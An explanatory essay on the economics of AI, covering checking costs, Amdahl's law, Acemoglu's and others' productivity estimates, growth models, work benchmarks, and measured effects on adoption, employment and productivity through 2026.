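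Even with full AGI, automating every task might not be worthwhile. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. AGI in this sense makes it possible to automate any task, but computing power is limited, so it may be better to leave some tasks to people and use the computers elsewhere.

### Breadth and cheap copying

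Economists call a technology general-purpose if many industries can use it, it keeps improving, and it leads its users to invent new products and ways of working. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Electric motors have no intelligence, so a technology can be general-purpose without general intelligence. Language models already have many uses and keep improving, but it is less certain that businesses will reorganise around them as they did around electricity.

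A system with modest skill can still have a large economic effect if it is useful to many people. Suppose a specialised system doubles the output of 10,000 radiologists. That would be like hiring 10,000 more. A general assistant that saves 100 million office workers six minutes a day would save 10 million hours daily, equal to the eight-hour workdays of 1.25 million people.

Copying adds to this effect. Each radiologist takes more than a decade to train, but once a company has trained a model, it can run more copies on any suitable chips. Potlogea and Ho (2025) argue in *AI and explosive growth redux* that AI labour can therefore grow much faster than the human workforce, and that this produces very fast growth in many economic models. But copies also share their weaknesses, so a thousand copies of a model may all misread the same form, whereas human clerks make different mistakes.

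### The cost of checking

Suppose a task takes a person h hours. If a model attempts it first, the person spends c hours checking the result, which is right with probability p. If it is wrong, the person does the task from scratch. The expected human time is

c + (1 − p) × h

This is less than h whenever c is less than p × h.

If a task takes a person four hours, the model succeeds 70% of the time and checking its work takes half an hour, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.7 hours. The model saves 2.3 hours on average, so for someone who earns $50 an hour, it is worth using if it costs less than $115. If checking takes three hours, the expected time is 4.2 hours, and the person is better off working alone.

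A model can be useful without being reliable. Even at the 50% success rate that METR uses for its main time horizons, a model saves time if checking takes less than half as long as doing the task. That success rate can therefore be valuable in software, where checking a program can be as quick as running its tests, but useless in law, where checking an opinion may mean rereading every case it cites.

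When checking is quick, the model can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 70% chance of success, the person in the example could reject bad attempts until one succeeded and spend an average of about 43 minutes (0.5 / 0.7 hours) on checking. The real saving would be smaller because failures aren't independent. GPT-5, for example, failed every time on some of METR's tasks.

The formula also assumes that the person notices every mistake. Suppose she misses one in ten, and each missed mistake takes 100 hours to put right. The expected time rises from 1.7 hours to

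0.5 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 100) ≈ 4.6 hours

which is worse than not using the model. This is one reason to expect slower adoption in medicine than in advertising, even if the model makes mistakes equally often in both.

### The work that remains

Even a perfect model speeds up only the part of a job that it does. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and a model makes nine of them go five times faster. Those nine hours shrink to 1.8, the tenth hour stays the same, and the whole job takes 2.8 hours. It goes about 3.6 times faster, not five. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

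speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

Here f is the share of the job that goes faster, and k is how many times faster it goes. However large k becomes, the job still takes at least an hour, so it can never go more than ten times faster. Improving the model also brings diminishing gains. Raising k from 5 to 50 saves about 97 minutes, but raising it further can save at most about 11 more.

The remaining hour often includes checking the model's work, and a more reliable model might shorten that too. But better software may not help if the hour is spent visiting a building site or persuading a client.

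### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on the whole economy comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025). He estimates the effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Under Hulten's theorem, which he uses, if costs fall slightly in one activity, TFP rises by the percentage saved times that activity's share of GDP. A 10% saving in an activity that makes up 5% of GDP therefore raises TFP by 0.5%.

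Acemoglu first circulated the estimate in 2024. Aghion and Bunel replied in *AI and Growth* (2024), using the same formula with different inputs. The gain over ten years is the product of the first four rows.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved on each task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
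| Labour's share of the value produced | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** | **9.7** |

Acemoglu's own upper limit, slightly below the figure in the table, is 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. It is this low mainly because his first two inputs together imply that AI will affect only 4.6% of the economy in ten years. He suspects that even 0.66% is too high, because the early studies measured savings on tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

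Aghion and Bunel's best criticism is that using the 23% for a whole decade assumes AI won't get any cheaper. That share comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated how many tasks would be profitable to automate at the costs of the time. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, as they had recently, the share rises to about 50%. Changing only this input would raise Acemoglu's figure to about 1.5% over ten years.

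Their 60% figure for exposure affects the result more and has weaker support. The study behind it rated the abilities that jobs require, not the tasks themselves, and it didn't measure shares of GDP. Across all the values they considered plausible, the gain ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. They estimated that AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it matched the electricity boom of the 1920s in Europe, and 0.8 if it matched the American digital boom of the late 1990s. But this method assumes that AI will be as important as those technologies, which is the point in dispute.

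According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic applied Acemoglu's framework to data on how people use Claude and estimated a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Such data can make the time savings look too large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's own institute published, uses evidence from field trials and leading firms instead. Its figures imply that AI reduces the time for a suitable task by 26% to 36%, compared with about 80% in an earlier estimate from conversations with Claude.

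### Weak links

Hulten's theorem works for small changes. If AI makes some tasks almost free, the gain depends on how easily more of those tasks can make up for a shortage of others. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, more of one task is useless without more of the others, just as extra bicycle wheels are useless without extra frames. When σ is above 1, plenty of one task can make up for very little of another.

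Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP. With σ below 1, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. If infinitely productive AI took over half of all paid labour, or about a third of GDP, the gain would depend on σ. GDP would rise by less than 20% with σ at 0.3 and by 50% with σ at 0.5. With σ at 0.75, it would more than triple.

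The calculation keeps the output of the remaining tasks fixed, which is an important omission. If all the displaced workers moved into those tasks, they could raise output there by at most half. With σ at 0.3, the total gain could then be as high as 78%. The gain therefore depends partly on whether displaced workers can change occupations, for example from accountant to electrician. Korinek and colleagues assume that such moves are slow and difficult.

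Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the sector's TFP growth up to 2023 would not have occurred. This supports the view that breadth matters, because most of the gain came from using machines for more tasks as the machines improved. But the estimate is rough, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic".

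They then simulated the future with σ at 0.3. If machines improve at the rate they have across private business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. If machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result only means that simulated growth keeps accelerating until the equations no longer apply.

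*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. For instance, the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13% growth by 2040 as Jones's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% because its author expects automation to come sooner.

### Automating every task

Some economic models, such as *GATE* (2025), a simulation from the AI research group Epoch AI, assume that enough computing power can eventually automate any task. In GATE, investment pays for more chips, the chips run more digital workers, and the extra output pays for more investment. In the default version, economic growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks.

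GATE also includes weak links. Its default settings correspond to a σ of about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use, but Potlogea and Ho report that much tighter bottlenecks usually didn't prevent a large acceleration in growth. They also tried a version in which investors are uncertain, AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers never find other tasks. In that version, growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

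The most important assumption is therefore that investors can add labour by buying chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE assumes software can replace people at every task, although many tasks would need robots. The simulation also implied that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho see this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may know of obstacles that GATE leaves out.

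Restrepo makes a similar assumption about automation but doesn't predict explosive growth. In his account, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science. People may keep some other work, such as crafts or hospitality. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power. One reason for the different conclusion is that Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, while in GATE a richer economy builds more of it.

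In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage depends on how much computing power it would take to replace them. Suppose replacing everyone's work would take 100 units of computing power, and the economy has 900. Labour then earns at most 10% of all income. If computing power grows to 99,900 units, labour's share falls to 0.1%, although wages needn't fall. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before AGI, but almost all further growth would go to the owners of computers.

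### Slow adoption and faster research

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had warned against reading too much into GPT-4's exam scores, expect AI to transform the economy slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, Narayanan says the effects will unfold "over decades". They argue that a new technology must pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model. Building the model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and law firms' adoption of the tool on a large scale is diffusion.

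Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes the view that people and organisations limited how fast earlier general-purpose technologies spread. Electricity is the standard example. Early electric factories kept the layout of water mills, with machines lined up along a central shaft. Productivity improved only from the 1910s, when small motors let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work. According to Aghion and Bunel, about thirty years passed between the invention and the gains.

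They use the same history to argue that AI's gains may be close, because machine learning became prominent in the 1990s, thirty years ago. But counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s. The comparison is better evidence that reorganising takes time than of how long it will take. Software also spreads more easily than motors did, since most offices already have computers and an internet connection.

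The most important reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI research can advance even if businesses such as law firms are slow to adopt AI. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts their account, in which progress needs feedback from real use, with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence almost entirely inside its own laboratory. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which gives this reply some support. The better models that result might be easier to adopt, for example because they need less checking or can connect themselves to a company's old software.

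In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI can improve itself. Amdahl's law shows how they could be right. If invention takes two years and adoption takes twenty, making invention ten times faster shortens the total from 22 years to 20.2. To shorten it much further, self-improvement would also have to speed up adoption.

AI could also speed up research in other fields. Aghion and Bunel point out that automating production raises growth only until everyone has adopted AI, whereas automating the discovery of ideas could raise it permanently. They leave this effect out of their estimate. AI has suggested millions of possible new materials, but someone still has to make and test them. Similarly, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix (a table of numbers) almost instantly, but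 people still have to decide which one to invert.

Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario. In their model, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and research still needs physical work. With their numbers, suddenly doubling all research effort would at first raise growth in total factor productivity (TFP) from 1% to 2% a year. TFP would be less than 4% higher than otherwise after four years, and about 25% higher in the long run. A thousandfold increase in research effort would eventually raise TFP about ninefold. The effect depends mainly on whether AI can multiply the whole research process or only the thinking. Korinek and colleagues call their 2030 estimate a likely lower bound, because they leave out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

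Automated research may also have limits unrelated to laboratories. According to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, some research has to happen in sequence, so running more AI researchers at once might not produce a runaway acceleration.

### Which inputs are out of date

The table below uses Korinek and colleagues' scenarios to compare the assumptions of 2024 with the position in mid-2026. The third row is the product of the first two. The savings are converted from the logarithms given in the paper.

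| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Time saved on each task | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

Acemoglu's figure of 19.9% for exposed tasks is probably out of date, because it comes from ratings made in 2023, before reasoning models or capable agents. The 14% for mid-2026 is a cautious measure of the work for which people already use AI. It covers only Claude, ignores tasks with little use and gives assistance half weight. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, since the first is a share of GDP and the second a share of working time, but a limit of about 20% for a decade now looks too low.

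Raising only the exposed share of the economy doesn't change the result much. If half the economy were exposed and Acemoglu's other inputs stayed the same, TFP would rise by about 1.8% over ten years. Better models can expose far more of the economy without having a large effect on output if most firms still find them too expensive or too hard to use.

The 23% is also out of date as a measure of costs, but adoption is still below Acemoglu's forecast. He expected AI to affect 4.6% of the economy within a decade, and the figures for mid-2026 imply that people did only about 1.4% of work with it. Even in the modest scenario, the share almost reaches 4.6% by 2030, about four years before the end of his forecast period.

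His estimate of a 27% saving per task is still consistent with the field trials. It came from studies of chat assistants, such as one that helped customer-service staff answer about 25% more enquiries after a few months. An agent that completes a day's programming could save far more, but only if its work is easy to check and the programmer has something else useful to do.

Some of the optimistic forecasts from 2025 also look wrong now. With its default settings, GATE predicted 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely, and actual investment in AI in 2025 was far below the forecast $25 trillion.

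Benchmark results cannot be used to revise estimates of σ. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, and published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Better language models also do not remove the need for physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave advances in robotics out of their scenarios, which is largely why the scenarios stop at 2030.

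## Economic effects measured so far

AI's effects look largest in tests of single tasks and smallest in statistics for whole economies. This is partly because a firm has to check the AI's work, fit it in with its other work and find a use for the time saved.

### Set tasks and whole projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main test of paid work, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own jobs, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's. In 2025 the best models matched or beat the professionals nearly half the time, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 did so 83% of the time.

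Models do much worse on whole freelance projects. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects that clients had paid for, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and web apps. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

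This rise isn't due only to the models, because the testers also improved the harness. They added a second agent that criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised the work until the second approved it or the money ran out.

Accumulating errors, as in the Tower of Hanoi, do not appear to be the main reason for the gap between the two tests. If they were, models would fail more often on longer projects, but the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. It is a coincidence that Fable 5's score is very close to the 16% of projects (0.83¹⁰) a model would complete if it had an independent 83% chance of getting each of ten parts right.

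The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a game in real time. Many of the freelance projects also require 3D, video or design software, which agents still operate badly. The GDPval tasks are self-contained, whereas a freelancer often has to work out what the client wants from a short brief and some photographs. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more context.

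Checking is also harder for a whole project. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client would have had to open the model to notice the problem. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead of people, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had passed 6.25%.

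The low success rate also makes the work more expensive than it looks, because a client who can't tell in advance which projects will succeed pays for the failures too. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the value of the 240 projects at more than $140,000, or about $600 each. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project. If it always spent the full amount, then at a success rate of 15.8% each acceptable result would cost about $950, not including the cost of checking. That figure is an upper bound, since most attempts cost less than $150.

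Epoch AI tried to automate its own work with newer models, using 11 tasks taken from its staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in a later round none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. These are few tasks from one unusual employer, but they show how a model can meet most of the requirements for a piece of work and still leave someone else to finish it.

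### Programmers who thought they were faster

Unlike these tests, a randomised trial by METR measured what happens when a person works with AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools from the first half of 2025.

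The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference to anything other than the AI tools. However, the sample was small, and the programmers may have had unusually little to gain from the tools because they knew their projects so well. Their experience with AI tools, the size of the projects and the projects' strict quality standards may also have affected the result.

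METR started a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. Many programmers withheld tasks from the study that they were no longer willing to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the estimates are likely too low. The original slowdown is therefore out of date as a measure of the tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save.

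### Adoption, revenue and profit

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

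In Europe, too, far fewer firms use AI heavily than use it at all. PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users* describes European Central Bank (ECB) research in which 70% of euro-area firms used AI in late 2025, but only 7% used it intensively. The 70% isn't comparable with the Census Bureau's figure of one quarter, because the ECB's surveys count a firm as a user if its employees use AI, even if the firm hasn't invested in it.

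Businesses that already pay for AI are using stronger models more. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that weekly requests per active business user rose 3.5-fold for OpenAI's frontier models between April and November 2026, and 1.4-fold for all its models. Use of frontier models tended to grow faster in departments for which GPT-5.6 had improved more on the GDPval benchmark. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, so benchmark gains account for only about 12% of the variation in that growth (0.34²).

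AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most people predicted. Benjamin Todd scored earlier forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. This revenue is good evidence that customers want AI, but it measures what they spend, and their gain could be much larger or smaller. It is also less than 0.1% of the world's annual output.

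Customers' profits have changed less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before.

Adoption can run ahead of measured gains for several reasons. An employee who uses a chatbot twice a month counts as a user but saves little time. Even an hour saved adds nothing to output unless the employee does something useful with it. Redesigning a firm's work around AI also takes staff time now, while the benefits come later, as they did with electric motors. And a firm's profit may not rise even when AI works well. If every accounting firm halves the time it spends on a tax return, competition will push down the price, and the gain will go to the clients.

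### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest sign of an effect on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 million and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of US firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

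Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (1 − 0.89 / 1.10). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

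The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost or left their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay was hardly affected.

This study compares occupations and doesn't observe which firms use AI, so anything else that hurt young people in exposed occupations after 2022 could produce the same gap. For example, US interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and some occupations depend more than others on cheap borrowing. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this, the decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, only changed from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

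Another possible explanation is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. This is plausible because exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged before ChatGPT. But by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, so the later decline was more than a correction. The pattern also remains after excluding technology firms and computer occupations, where over-hiring is the most familiar explanation.

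Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 17.9-point decline shrank to 9.1 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8.0 points and no longer statistically significant. Something unrelated to AI may have reduced demand for young graduates, or AI may have reduced it because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach from books. If AI did, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure. The data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

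The absence of a gap among experienced workers makes a general fall in demand for these occupations less likely, but a hiring slowdown could also produce this pattern. If firms hire less and keep the staff they have, young people suffer most because they are looking for their first jobs. Exposed jobs are also more likely to require a degree, so more of their entrants arrive after 22 and depend on current hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree.

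The figures from ADP's data are not presented as estimates of what AI caused. The gap is smaller in national surveys, and estimates that compare workers within the same firm have become more sensitive to how researchers set them up. AI is still a plausible cause of part of the gap, especially because the decline is concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks.

### Denmark and the euro area

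For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. They asked workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI whether they used chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared changes in pay and hours between workers who adopted chatbots and those who didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups and of anything that affects both equally, such as a change in interest rates.

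The study found no effect, and a later version rules out any effect larger than 2% after two years. The result was the same for early-career jobs, heavy users and workplaces that had invested substantially in AI. This estimate is much more precise than most null results, which often mean only that the sample was too small.

Work had changed in ways these averages do not show. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, that workers reported being more productive, and that AI-related tasks were widespread. Employers had reorganised jobs to include work such as overseeing AI and integrating it with other systems. According to a summary of the study, workers who adopted chatbots also tended to move into better-paid occupations, but too few had made such a move to affect average pay.

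The Danish and American results could both be right. Comparing workers who adopted AI with those who didn't leaves out people who were never hired, although comparing workplaces should pick up at least part of a fall in hiring. If AI lowered demand for a whole occupation, adopters and non-adopters could both lose, and comparing them would miss the loss. The first Danish surveys also predate capable agents, whereas the American gap was still growing in mid-2026.

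Firms in the euro area that use AI a lot seem slightly more inclined to hire. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the ECB economists Lebastard and Sondermann used a 2025 survey of about 5,000 firms. They found no overall difference in hiring between firms that used AI and those that didn't, but firms that used it significantly were about 4% more likely to take on staff. Firms that used AI to cut labour costs hired less and laid off more people, but only 15% of users gave this as a reason.

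The survey collects data directly from firms, but it can't show that AI led them to hire. A growing firm may buy AI and recruit staff for the same reason. Lebastard and Sondermann adjusted for turnover, profit and investment, which reduces this problem, but the data don't capture other factors, such as a manager's ambition. The survey also doesn't record the age of new employees, so it can't show whether firms that hired more people overall stopped hiring graduates.

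Freelance work might respond sooner than employment, since clients can stop buying it without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Freelancers on other projects could still have lost work, so the finding doesn't establish that freelancers gained on average.

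### Time saved and output gained

ECB economists have also asked workers how much time AI saves them. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports that the share of workers using AI in 11 euro-area countries rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. The median user reported saving three hours a week. If the mean were also three hours, the average saving across all workers, including those who don't use AI, would be about 1.6 hours a week (0.52 × 3), or around 4% of a 37-hour week.

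Multiplying Korinek and colleagues' mid-2026 figures for AI's share of work and the time it saves gives a saving of only 0.4% to 0.5% of working time. Their estimate is deliberately cautious and covers a different population, but neither fact easily explains a tenfold difference. Inaccurate self-reports probably explain some of it, since METR's programmers badly misjudged their own speed.

If workers used the time they saved to produce more, a gain of 4% should show up in national figures for output per hour within a few years. A gain of 0.4% would be almost impossible to detect, because productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next.

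Spending on data centres makes the figures even harder to interpret. National accounts count a new data centre as investment, so it raises GDP while it is being built, even if nobody ever uses the chips productively. If a country with a GDP of $30 trillion spends $300 billion more on data centres than the year before, that adds as much as 1% to GDP. If $200 billion of the extra spending pays for imported chips, the increase is only about 0.3%, because imports are another country's output. If spending stays at the higher level the following year, it adds nothing to that year's growth.

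Economists try to separate the two effects by subtracting the contribution of capital:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × growth in hours worked

Here α is capital's share of income. If output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 0.5%, and α is 0.4, then TFP grows by 3 − 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.1%. Output per hour grows by 2.5%, but more than half of that comes from giving each worker more equipment. A data-centre boom can therefore raise output per hour without any improvement in how firms work. The remaining 1.1% includes the effects of anything else that raises output, such as better management or recovery from a bad year, so a rise in TFP alone wouldn't show that AI had caused it.

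### Which predictions have come true

The predictions of fast adoption and revenue growth have come true, and when forecasters were wrong, they mostly predicted too little growth. The warning that AI would make it harder for young people to start a career fits the American payroll data, though nobody has shown how much of the change AI caused. Employers have begun to reorganise work, as the history of electricity suggested they would have to.

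Widespread job losses haven't appeared in ADP's data, in Denmark or among the firms in the ECB's data. Researchers also haven't found a productivity gain that they can clearly attribute to using AI. These results are so far closer to Acemoglu's low estimate than to the economic models that predict explosive growth, but in those models growth accelerates only once AI can do a much larger share of all work. Most of the employment and productivity data come from before the language models of autumn 2026, so they don't measure the effects of those systems.
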